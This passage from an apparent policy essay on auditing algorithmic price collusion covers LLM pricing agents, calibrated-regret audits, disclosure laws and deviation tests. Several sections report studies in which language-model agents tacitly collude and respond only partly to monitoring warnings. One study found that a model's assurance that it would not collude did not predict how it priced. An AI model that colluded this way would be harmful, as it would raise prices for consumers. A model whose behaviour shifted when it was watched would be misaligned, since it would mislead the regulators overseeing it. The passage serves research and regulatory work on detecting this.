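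Some rewards have a similar effect without including anyone else's profit. An engineer could reward a policy for staying close to the local average price, or penalise it for being the first to cut prices. An auditor therefore has to work out what behaviour the formula rewards, because a search for the word "competitor" will miss terms like these. The formula can also help the defence, as it might in the Atlantic City case if the software's objective left out gambling.

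### Discount factors, data and updates

The discount factor can determine whether high prices last. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language-model sellers compete in the standard market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They wrote a discount factor into each seller's prompt and ran each combination ten times. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two sellers with a factor of 0, meaning only the current round counted, settled at the Nash price of 1.47, and a mixed pair settled at 1.62.

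Rivals' prices are the most important input, because a policy that doesn't observe a price cut can't punish it. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of the two patient sellers, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In a smaller set of runs with a commercial model, GPT-5-mini, it fell from 2.31 to 2.09, which is still above the monopoly price. A list of inputs can therefore show that a policy is able to react to its rivals, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

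Whether the rivals' data are public is relevant to intent. An authority should ask about training and live use separately, because a policy may have learned from competitors' private figures even if it never sees them when it sets a price. Under the Justice Department's settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data in live recommendations, and any non-public data it trains its models on must be at least a year old.

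A regulator should also examine any simulator used in training, because a pricing policy learns to respond to the rivals it trained against. If the simulated rivals always match a price cut at once, the policy will learn that cuts are unprofitable, however real competitors would respond. A programmer may have chosen such rivals to discourage price cuts, or because matching is easy to program.

The update schedule is the easiest item to overlook. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which two sellers take their prices from the same language model. The language model has some leaning towards high prices, which changes as it is retrained, and its settings determine how closely its answers follow that leaning. If they follow it loosely, prices become competitive in the long run. Above a critical point, collusion becomes a possible long-run outcome too. Engineers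 usually want consistent answers, so good engineering practice could push sellers past that point. In the revised version of the paper, *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, larger batches of data also make collusion more likely, because they smooth out random fluctuations that might return the sellers to competition. These results are theoretical, and nobody has shown the effect in a real market, but they give an auditor a reason to ask for settings that look routine.

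### Two harmless-looking prompts

With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the reward function, and small changes in wording can change prices a lot. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate GPT-4 agents set prices for the two firms in the standard market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula, and the researchers did not tell it that its rival was a computer. In different runs they multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model handled some price levels differently.

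"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged experiments, including risky or aggressive ones, and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

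Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash price. Prices averaged 1.69 under P2 and were significantly higher under P1, where some runs exceeded the monopoly price and joint profits were close to the monopoly level. When asked, P1 agents consistently agreed that undercutting a rival sells more, so the information in P2 did not cause the difference. When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, both charged more than the Nash price, and the P2 agent charged less and earned more.

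A lawyer who compared the two texts might well worry more about P2, because it mentions risk and aggression, although P1 costs consumers more. Fish and colleagues also tried a change that economic theory would recommend, rewriting P2 to state that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. This should weaken the case for patience, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often in their notes. This doesn't contradict the large effect that Keppo and colleagues found, since a mild preference for early profit is much weaker than a discount factor of zero.

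The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, includes a test of GPT-5.2 with P1, in which the newer model did not price competitively on its own. The average price was 1.79, and the profit-based Collusion Index works out at about 0.43.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs for each prompt. P1 again produced higher prices and profits than P2, but both were lower than with GPT-4. Prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of the P1 runs and 29% of the P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below the Nash price. The same P2 text accompanied supracompetitive prices on one model and competitive prices on the other, so an authority that collected only the prompts could not tell the two cases apart.

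Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulated a similar two-firm market in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome. Because even a translation may matter, a disclosure has to contain the exact text of the prompts, not just a summary, along with the model version and the settings.

The training data of the model itself are mostly out of reach. A shop that rents a language model doesn't have them, and Fish and colleagues note that tracing an output to particular training documents is an unsolved problem. They add that models may learn about collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and from papers like theirs.

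### Telling a model not to collude

If wording matters this much, a firm could simply tell its model to compete. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory.

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They left out the notes that Fish and colleagues' agents wrote for themselves, started the agents close to the Nash price and averaged prices over all 300 rounds of 20 runs. With an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the average price was 1.669. When they added to the prompt that it was imperative to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion, the average rose to 1.900, which is higher than the 1.782 they got by telling the agents outright to collude.

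But the agents did not become better at colluding. If both firms had charged 1.900 throughout, their profit-based index would have been close to 1. It was 0.188, so the prices must have been scattered, with firms often charging too much to maximize their own profits. Consumers paid more and the firms earned less than with the plain instruction. The margins of error were wide, at ±0.183 for the higher average price and ±0.070 for the lower one, so the two ranges just overlap. Adding a definition of a cartel from Wikipedia raised the average further, to 2.068.

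Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.312 by default, but 1.044 when the researchers told them to avoid collusion without explaining how. The lower price is far below the Nash price and barely above the cost of 1. Each condition had only five runs, but the gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

| Study and model | Instruction added | Price before | Price after |
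|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | Avoid collusion | 1.669 | 1.900 |
| Riemer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Avoid collusion | 1.554 | 1.474 |
| Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 with P1 | Warning that the market is monitored | 1.730 | 1.582 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 with P2 | Warning that the market is monitored | 1.398 | 1.453 |

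The most likely explanation is the choice of model. When Riemer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same instruction, its price fell to 1.474, almost exactly the Nash price. Their small model also followed other unusual instructions badly. When told to maximise demand, which requires the lowest possible price, it charged 1.839. It seems to have recognised that the instruction about collusion called for some change, but not which one. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text made it less rational.

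GPT-5-mini may have misinterpreted its task in a different way, taking competition to mean selling at cost. That holds in the textbook case of identical products, but the sellers in this market offer slightly different ones. In Keppo and colleagues' runs, it also charged about 1.05 when the discount factor was 0 and nobody had mentioned collusion. At 1.044 a firm earns about a tenth of its Nash profit, so a real shop would soon delete the instruction.

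The studies also differ in that Keppo and colleagues showed agents their own previous strategy each round and reported only the price at which they settled, whereas Riemer and colleagues included the early rounds. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

Warnings work less well than direct instructions on capable models. Garra added a notice that the market was monitored, in seven runs per condition. The P1 price fell by about a third of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices, but six of the seven runs stayed above the Nash price. Deducting a penalty from the profits of firms that kept prices high lowered the P1 price further, to 1.508, although the agents never saw the penalty formula. Riemer and colleagues' small model charged 1.619 when told that the government was monitoring its behaviour and 1.716 when told that it was monitoring its thoughts, neither clearly different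 from 1.669.

A "do not collude" instruction in a firm's prompt is some evidence of good intentions, but its effect on the firm's prices is unknown until someone tests that text on that model. Asking the model whether it will collude does not replace the test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude if it helped them set prices, it replied that it would not.

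### Disclosure laws and the trade-secret objection

In the United States, the main proposal is the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would require firms that set prices by algorithm to disclose that they do so, and it would let antitrust enforcers audit the algorithm. It would also ban using competitors' non-public data to inform or train a pricing algorithm. If direct competitors shared sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices, courts would presume an agreement, the element the hotel plaintiffs struggled to establish.

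The ban could not work without disclosure of training data, because nobody can tell from a price which data the policy learned from. The ban would not cover two firms that each train a program on public prices. The authority could still audit those firms, but it would get a one-page description like that of the Calvano programs and would need another method to learn more.

Existing disclosure laws were written for purposes other than antitrust. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since late 2025, requires businesses to notify shoppers when they use personal data to set an individual price. It is meant to protect buyers from personalised prices, and the notice contains no information about rivals. The EU's AI Act is closer to what an antitrust auditor would need. It requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to document what the system is designed to optimise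 and where its training data came from. High-risk systems include those that price life and health insurance, but not those that price petrol, hotel rooms or goods in a shop. Lawmakers could extend a similar duty to pricing software without inventing a new kind of document.

Firms object that a pricing policy is a trade secret, since a rival who learned how a shop responds to price cuts could exploit the pattern. This is a strong argument against publication. Antitrust is another reason not to publish, because firms that could read each other's pricing rules would find it easier to coordinate. The law firm Winston & Strawn, which Fish and colleagues quote, advises companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, since regulators could treat publication as a way of communicating with competitors.

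The objection is much weaker against confidential disclosure to an authority. Agencies already handle secret cost and customer data in merger reviews, and American federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime. An agency can also begin with information that would not help a rival, such as the fact that a firm maximises its own profit. The trained policy and the customer data are worth protecting, but an authority could inspect them on the firm's own computers. Some risk of a leak remains, and small firms would have to pay to keep records that most of them will never have to show.

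Many firms could not comply with a disclosure duty because they bought their pricing software and know little about it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department telling lawyers that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. A disclosure duty that also covered vendors would give their customers a reason to ask for the information before signing a contract.

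The authority also has to know that the files are genuine. Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor prompts in practice, and they note that firms may have no incentive to tell their models to compete. An employee can quickly change a prompt and restore it before an inspection. A law could require firms to keep a dated copy of every prompt, model version and setting, with a log of the resulting prices, so that an auditor could rerun an old prompt and compare the prices. This works only while the old model is available, and language model providers regularly withdraw earlier versions.

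## Testing a firm's own price records

A pricing log records what a policy actually charged, whatever objective or prompt the firm disclosed. It is poor evidence of what the policy would do in situations that never came up, but an auditor can use it to check whether the prices made sense for a firm pursuing only its own profit. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turned that check into a statistical audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. The authority needs no source code or data from rivals. Unlike in the audit that Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose, it also doesn't have to query the frozen policy.

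### Competition as a best reply

Hartline and colleagues define a seller as non-colluding if it approximately best responds to its market, meaning that no other price would have earned it noticeably more, given what its rivals charged and what buyers wanted. Cartel members fail this condition because each passes up a price cut that would raise its profit.

Any seller can meet the condition, whatever its rivals do. The condition also allows prices that move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know that demand is higher then, and each can still be charging its best price.

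With this audit, an authority could issue roughly the kind of order that Stephen Breyer thought a court could hardly devise, and check whether the firm obeyed it. The order would let the firm respond to its rivals' current prices but forbid it from keeping its own price high on the expectation that they would match a cut. Such an order would go further than current American law.

### Calibrated regret

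Hartline and colleagues illustrate the idea with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. One buyer arrives each round, with a random value between 0 and 1 for each product. The buyer picks the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither value exceeds its price. The Nash prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude at about 0.60 and 0.66, seller 1's average profit per round rises from 0.159 to 0.171 and seller 2's from 0.114 to 0.120.

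We can calculate what seller 1 gives up by colluding if we hold its rival's price at 0.66. When seller 1 charges p, a share 1 − p of buyers value its product above that price. For any p up to 0.66, it loses 0.34²/2, or 0.0578, of all buyers because the rival offers them a better deal. Its chance of a sale is therefore 0.9422 − p, and its profit at a cost of 0.1 is (p − 0.1)(0.9422 − p).

| Seller 1's price | Chance of a sale | Profit if cost is 0.10 | Profit if cost is 0.26 |
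|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.442 | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| 0.52 | 0.422 | 0.177 | 0.110 |
| 0.55 | 0.392 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| 0.60 | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.116 |
| 0.65 | 0.292 | 0.161 | 0.114 |

Seller 1's best price is halfway between 0.1 and 0.9422, or about 0.52. It charges 0.60 and so earns about 0.006 a round, or 3.5%, less than it could. Seller 2 charges 0.66 against seller 1's 0.60 and earns about 0.009 a round less than it could.

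Calibrated regret generalises this calculation to a seller that charges many different prices. It is the most a seller could have gained by picking a replacement for each price it used:

$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p)) - (p-c)\,x^t(p)\Big]$$

T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost, and xᵗ(p) is the amount it would have sold in round t at price p. The algorithm chooses its price at random with probabilities πᵗ, so the formula averages over the possible prices using those probabilities. The replacement rule σ assigns a new price to each old one, for example changing every 0.60 to 0.52 and leaving every 0.30 unchanged. A seller that learns to compete may charge bad prices at first, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

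The formula holds the rival's prices fixed. Under that assumption, either program in the Calvano market could have raised its profit in a round by about a tenth by cutting its price from 1.78 to 1.60. That gain counts as regret whether or not the programs had learned to punish price cuts, so an auditor using this test doesn't need to settle that dispute.

### Estimating sales at prices the firm rarely charged

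No log contains the sales a firm would have made at other prices, so the auditor has to estimate them. Hartline and colleagues require the firm to record three things in every round: the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. The auditor then divides the quantity by the probability of the price drawn:

$$\hat{x}^t(p) = \frac{x^t(p)}{\pi^t(p)}\ \text{ if the firm charged } p \text{ in round } t,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

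A regulator can use a firm's own records to estimate what it would have sold at a given price, by dividing its sales at that price by the probability that it charged that price. Statisticians call this a propensity-score estimate. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.60 with probability 95% and 0.52 with probability 5%, while its rival stays at 0.66. In 1,000 rounds, seller 1 charges 0.52 about 50 times and sells about 21 units at that price. Dividing 21 by 0.05 gives an estimate of about 420 units for charging 0.52 in all 1,000 rounds. The estimate for any single round is either zero or much too large, but the errors cancel out over a long record.

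An auditor needs to know the probability with which the firm chose each price, because that choice may depend on demand. If a shop mostly tries 0.52 on quiet days, a simple average of its sales at 0.52 will understate demand. Dividing each day's sales at 0.52 by the probability of charging 0.52 that day corrects for this. The correction works only if the firm draws its prices with the probabilities it reports, and Hartline and colleagues note that it could prove this with standard cryptography.

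Many algorithms always charge the price they rate highest, so their records can't be used to estimate what other prices would have earned. A firm using one can add a wrapper that picks a random price from the full list in a small share of rounds and otherwise uses the algorithm's choice. The wrapper works with any well-behaved algorithm, but the random prices cost the firm some profit.

### The pass rule and the data it needs

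The authority sets a target regret r and a range of plausible costs. The auditor estimates the regret for each cost in the range and keeps the lowest estimate. The auditor then adds a margin of error, which grows when the record is short or the firm rarely tried some of its prices. The firm passes if the total is at most 2r. A firm with too little evidence therefore fails, even if it is competing honestly.

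If the record is long enough, a seller whose true regret is at most r will pass with high probability, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will fail with high probability. Hartline and colleagues make no promise about sellers in between. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

$$T = 2\ln\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

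where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π̲ is the smallest probability the firm gives to any price, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. Halving the target regret quadruples the record.

Suppose the sellers in the example market choose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95, the target is 0.006, the confidence level is 95%, and the firm tries each price at least 1% of the time. The formula then requires about 1.8 trillion rounds. A hotel that changed its price 100 times a day would produce 36,500 rounds a year, so it would need roughly 50 million years.

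Trying prices more often would shorten the required record but add regret. If an honest seller 1 tried each of the 19 prices with probability 1%, the random prices alone would add about 0.013 of regret a round, which is above the pass mark of 0.012. Cutting each probability to 0.1% would reduce that regret to about 0.0013 but lengthen the required record to about 170 trillion rounds.

The formula covers the worst case, and a real estimate may become accurate much sooner, but the small regret is still a serious obstacle. The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of its distance from the best price, so a seller that overcharged by 0.04 instead of 0.08 would lose only about 0.0016 a round. An auditor has to detect very small differences in profit to find overcharges that matter to buyers.

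### Leaving some prices untried

The original audit works only if the firm might charge any price on the list in any round. Some firms have good reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, therefore replaced the regret estimate with a pessimistic one, the highest regret that is consistent with the record. Their method has four steps:

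1. The auditor estimates sales at the prices the firm did try, as before. For an untried price, the auditor uses the estimate for the nearest lower price that the firm tried, since a higher price cannot sell more. If the firm tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.
2. For each price the firm charged, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, and then adds up the gains.
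3. The auditor repeats this for every cost in the plausible range and keeps the lowest total.
4. The auditor adds the margin of error and compares the result with 2r.

In the example market, with the rival at 0.66, this would let seller 1 skip nine of the 19 prices. Even if every buyer bought at 0.25, the profit would be only 0.15, so the firm doesn't need to test that price or anything below it. It can also skip 0.80 and above, but it does need to test the prices in between. If it tried 0.50 and 0.60 but never 0.55, the auditor would assume that 0.55 sells as well as 0.50, and the pessimistic regret would rise by about 0.022, several times the target. A firm that charged 0.60 in every round would fail, because the auditor would have to assume that every buyer would have bought at 0.55.

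Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this one and still reliably fail sellers with lasting regret. They also propose a way to approximate the probabilities when a firm kept no record of them. The auditor can use how often each price appears within a short period, provided that the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly.

### The assumed cost decides the verdict

The auditor rarely knows a firm's cost, so it is hard to tell whether a high price comes from collusion or from high costs. The last column of the table above shows that at a cost of 0.26, seller 1's best reply to a rival's price of 0.66 is 0.60, which is also the price it charges when it colludes.

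If seller 1 always charges 0.60, its regret at an assumed cost c is ((0.258 − c)/2)². That is 0.0062 at the true cost of 0.10, 0.0029 at 0.15 and 0.0008 at 0.20. The auditor keeps the lowest regret across the range of plausible costs, so if that range includes 0.26, seller 1's regret is almost zero and it appears to be competing perfectly.

This can happen without any dishonesty. In 100 simulation runs for their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues gave two memoryless Q-learning programs the sellers' true costs and let them compete for a million rounds per run. The programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006, so an auditor who knew the cost would have flagged the program. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, so an auditor who allowed costs that high would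 have cleared it.

That comparison used the estimates without the margin of error. For a million rounds with so little random pricing, the formula gives a margin of about 150. No price in this market exceeds 0.95, so every seller would have failed if the margin had been included. The simulation suggests that the estimates are informative long before the formal guarantee applies, but an authority that relied on them would have to defend a less certain verdict.

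Hartline and colleagues suggest that the authority investigate the industry, much as a court does under the rule of reason, to narrow the range of possible costs. Vendors of pricing software could also log the cost that each client enters. Even an accurate cost figure can mislead, though, if the firm earns money elsewhere from the same customer. A casino-hotel's guests gamble, for example, so the net cost of filling a room may be below zero. An auditor who counted only the cost of cleaning the room would understate the hotel's regret from charging a high rate.

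### Why one fixed price is too weak a comparison

A simpler test would compare the firm's profit with what it could have earned by charging the best single price throughout, but a colluding seller can pass it. The test is attractive because many standard learning algorithms are guaranteed to limit the shortfall, known as regret.

Suppose seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, matching seller 2's price. Its average profit is about 0.178 a round. The best single price, 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so the seller has no regret on this test. The gain from its private information offsets the loss from colluding. Calibrated regret separates the two, because the replacement rule can keep 0.30 and change every 0.66 to 0.52, which would add about 0.019 a round to its profit.

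The trick does not require private information. The 2025 paper constructs a market without any, in which one seller manipulates a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm. Both sellers charge prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would by competing, and neither has lasting regret against a fixed price.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, reached a similar conclusion for a logit market like Calvano's. They proved that when every buyer must buy from one of the two sellers, two algorithms with no regret against a fixed price can sustain arbitrarily high prices. If both algorithms eliminate calibrated regret, they almost always end up within two price steps of the Nash price. Some common algorithms without that guarantee also end up there, because they stop using any price that has nearly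 always done worse than another. Q-learning programs can avoid this outcome because they count future profits, so they may forgo a price cut that would raise immediate profit.

### High prices without threats

Nisan and Zerah's guarantee depends on both sellers' algorithms. If only one seller has low calibrated regret, prices can stay high even though neither seller threatens the other, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). In the paper, a seller using a learning algorithm faces a rival that draws its price at random from the same distribution every round. The rival never reacts, so it cannot punish a price cut.

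In a simple example, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. The buyer chooses the cheaper one and will pay up to 1. Competition would push the price close to zero. But the rival draws prices between 0.37 and 1, with a 0.37/x chance that the price is at least x, so it charges 1 in 37% of rounds.

The learning seller wins a round when the rival's price is higher than its own. If it charges x, this happens with probability 0.37/x, so it earns 0.37 on average whatever x is. A slight adjustment to the rival's distribution makes prices just below 1 the most profitable, and the learning seller settles there. The rival then wins every round in which it draws less than 1 and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, close to three quarters of the monopoly price. In the paper's numerical evidence, prices are at that level or higher.

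Neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. The learning seller is already making its best reply to the rival's prices, which don't depend on what it does. The rival could undercut the learning seller for a while, but the learning seller would then lower its prices too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that the rival doesn't have to find the ideal price distribution. Prices end up far above the competitive level as long as the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

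An authority that audited only the learning seller would find no regret and correctly clear it, but buyers would go on paying high prices. To find the problem, it would have to audit the rival, which has a regret of about 0.63 because it could have earned almost 1 a round by always charging slightly less than the learning seller. The authority needs records from every significant seller in the market, including those that set prices by hand or with a simple rule, because a firm that uses no learning algorithm may be the reason prices are high.

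It is less clear what the authority should do about the rival it has found. Aaron Roth, one of the five researchers behind the result, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", and that this historically hasn't been illegal. Jason Hartline replied that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a seller must always have some way to avoid it. He would allow only algorithms with no calibrated regret, but conceded that this wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when the algorithms compete with humans.

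In his review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) accepts that an auditor cannot tell a seller that deliberately commits to a high price from one that charges it out of ignorance, and he calls both uncompetitive. This standard is defensible for software because good algorithms are easy to obtain, but the price log contains no evidence of collusive intent in either case. A firm that fails the test has set prices that serve its own interests poorly, and the authority would still have to find out why, unless lawmakers made failing the test an offence.

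### What one firm's log leaves out

The regret estimate describes one run of an algorithm. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the seller runs the competitive one, it passes the audit, and they accept this result because they can prove that no audit of the records alone could do better. A pass is therefore weak evidence about whether the algorithm tends to collude, and an authority would have to repeat the audit for as long as the firm used the software.

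The audit also assumes that the firm's cost stays the same throughout the record, but a petrol station's wholesale cost can change daily. If the station raises its price whenever its cost goes up, an auditor who assumes a single cost may read some of those prices as mistakes. Splitting the record into short periods would help, but each period would then contain even less data.

Because the formula compares profits round by round, it can also penalise a firm that plans ahead in ways that benefit buyers. A new shop may charge low prices to win regular customers. It would show regret at its true cost, since a higher price would have earned more on each of those days. Software that optimises badly will also fail. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in this, because a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use such software. That seems harsh on a small shop with a crude pricing rule. An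 auditor could at least check whether the firm would have earned more by charging lower prices, as a cartel member would, or higher ones.

Tests of a single firm can also miss coordination that appears only when several firms' prices are examined together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for bidding agents.

### Cartel screens

Competition authorities already look for cartels with statistical screens, which search prices or bids for patterns that are unusual among competing firms. One standard screen removes the part of each firm's bids that public information explains and checks whether the remainders are correlated across firms. It needs data from several firms, but public data is often enough, and the firms don't have to randomise their prices or keep special logs.

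Honest firms' prices are correlated too, which makes it hard to detect collusion from correlation. Xu and colleagues analysed 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen for collusion had to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, which is 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require. A longer record did not lower the threshold, because honest bids really were correlated.

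Learning algorithms may add to this background. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in some games an algorithm that eliminates its calibrated regret against an ordinary learning rival inevitably creates useful correlation between their choices, even though each observes only its own payoffs. They conclude that a ban on every implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also affect those that compete well. They would prefer statistical tests on real pricing data, legal protection for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how much correlation to expect among real shops.

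Some screens resemble the regret audit more closely. In 2022 Sylvain Chassang and colleagues published a test for procurement auctions that estimates how a firm's chances of winning would have changed if it had bid differently. According to Hartline and colleagues, the test allows a firm's cost to vary from one auction to the next, unlike their own audit. But it requires every participant's bids and a known rule for choosing the winner. Procurement agencies have both, but an authority looking at online shops would have to make assumptions about how buyers choose.

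An authority could screen public prices to decide which markets deserve attention, and then ask the firms in those markets for their logs. But the logs will contain the probabilities the regret audit needs only if the firms were already recording them.

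## Probing a frozen policy with forced price changes

Tacit collusion depends on what would happen if a firm cut its price, but a price log records only what followed the prices firms actually charged. An auditor with frozen copies of the firms' policies can run a deviation test, which forces one firm's price away from its usual level and records how the rival's policy responds. Such tests supplied the main evidence that learned pricing policies collude by punishing price cuts, though several groups of economists have since challenged that interpretation.

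### Access to every firm's policy

In the Calvano market, a frozen policy works like a lookup table. The auditor enters the last round's two prices and gets back the price the program would charge next, so 225 queries reveal everything one program would do. The auditor also needs the other firm's policy, because both firms' prices determine the next state. The authority therefore needs a copy from every significant seller, including firms it doesn't suspect, and a seller that sets its prices by hand has no policy to copy.

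According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, the authority must also know which variables each policy reads, which values they can take, how many past rounds the policy remembers and which prices it can choose. It doesn't need the source code or the training data. A firm could keep a frozen copy of the policy on its own computers and answer queries through an interface. The authority would still have to confirm that the copy matches the policy that sets the real prices, which it could do by entering situations from the firm's price log and comparing the answers with the recorded prices. Even an accurate copy goes out of date if the live policy keeps learning.

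An auditor needs only the policies to trace prices after a forced cut. To work out whether the cut was profitable, the auditor also needs estimates of demand and cost, which are as hard to get here as in the regret audit.

### The drop and the return

Calvano and colleagues ran the test in four steps:

1. They switched off learning and let two trained programs play until they reached their usual prices, for example 1.78 each.
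2. For one round they forced program 1 to charge whatever earned the most against 1.78 in that round, which is about 1.60. Program 2 still charged 1.78.
3. They released program 1, so that both programs again chose prices from their own tables.
4. They recorded prices until the programs settled, and compared program 1's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

Program 2 responded to a forced cut from 1.78 by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Program 1 also charged a low price once it could set its own price again. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

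The forced cut earns program 1 about 0.032 extra in the round it happens. If both programs charge 1.54 in the next round, each earns about 0.250 instead of 0.323, so program 1 loses more in that round than it gained from the cut. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced program 1's discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4%.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm that keeps its price high earns high profits and a firm that cuts it faces a price war. As evidence, they cited small forced cuts after which both prices fell below the forced price in the next round. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not be expected to overshoot like that.

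### Other ways to get the same pattern

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed a pair of policies that produces the same pattern although one firm could undercut the other forever. Each firm has only two prices, the Nash price (low) and the monopoly price (high), and reacts to the last round as follows:

| Last round: firm 1, firm 2 | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
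|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| High, low | High | High |
| Low, high | Low | Low |
| Low, low | High | High |

If an auditor forces firm 1 to charge the low price once, both firms charge the low price in the next round and the high price after that. Firm 1 earns 0.368 instead of 0.338 in the first round but only 0.223 in the second, so it loses overall unless it discounts future profits very heavily. An observer would see a price cut, a price war and a return to cooperation.

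If an auditor forces firm 2 to charge the low price, firm 1 doesn't react, and it would keep charging the high price even if firm 2 undercut it in every round. Firm 2 could raise its profit by 9% that way, so the high price isn't protected against undercutting. In this example, an auditor could find the flaw by testing both firms. With 15 prices, there are far more ways to depart from the usual price, and the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list them all. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a proper test should also include permanent price cuts and price rises.

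They also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs on the two-price game. About 53% ended with strategies that were not mutual best responses, although both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time. But 41% of the pairs learned a real punishment rule called win-stay, lose-shift. Under this rule, a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found, in a simplified market, that the most successful programs learn this rule.

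Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price rise can set off a price war too. Their programs sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and then responded to departures from them with price wars. Such a strategy can be an equilibrium, but a human cartel would be unlikely to start a price war because a member raised its price.

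Ordinary competition explains part of the response to a forced price cut. In the Calvano market, the best one-round reply to a price of 1.78 is about 1.60, and the best reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, so a seller that isn't trying to punish its rival still lowers its price when the rival does. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, calculated what such a seller would have done after each forced cut and subtracted it from the response they observed. This competitive response accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment. The rest was too uncertain for them to say whether keeping the same rival taught their agents to punish.

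In the same experiment, the agents sorted prices into four broad bands. In 43% of the tests, the forced cut left the price in the same band, so the rival's policy could not detect it. An auditor who tried only one size of cut might wrongly conclude that the rival does not respond.

### The best plan against a frozen rival

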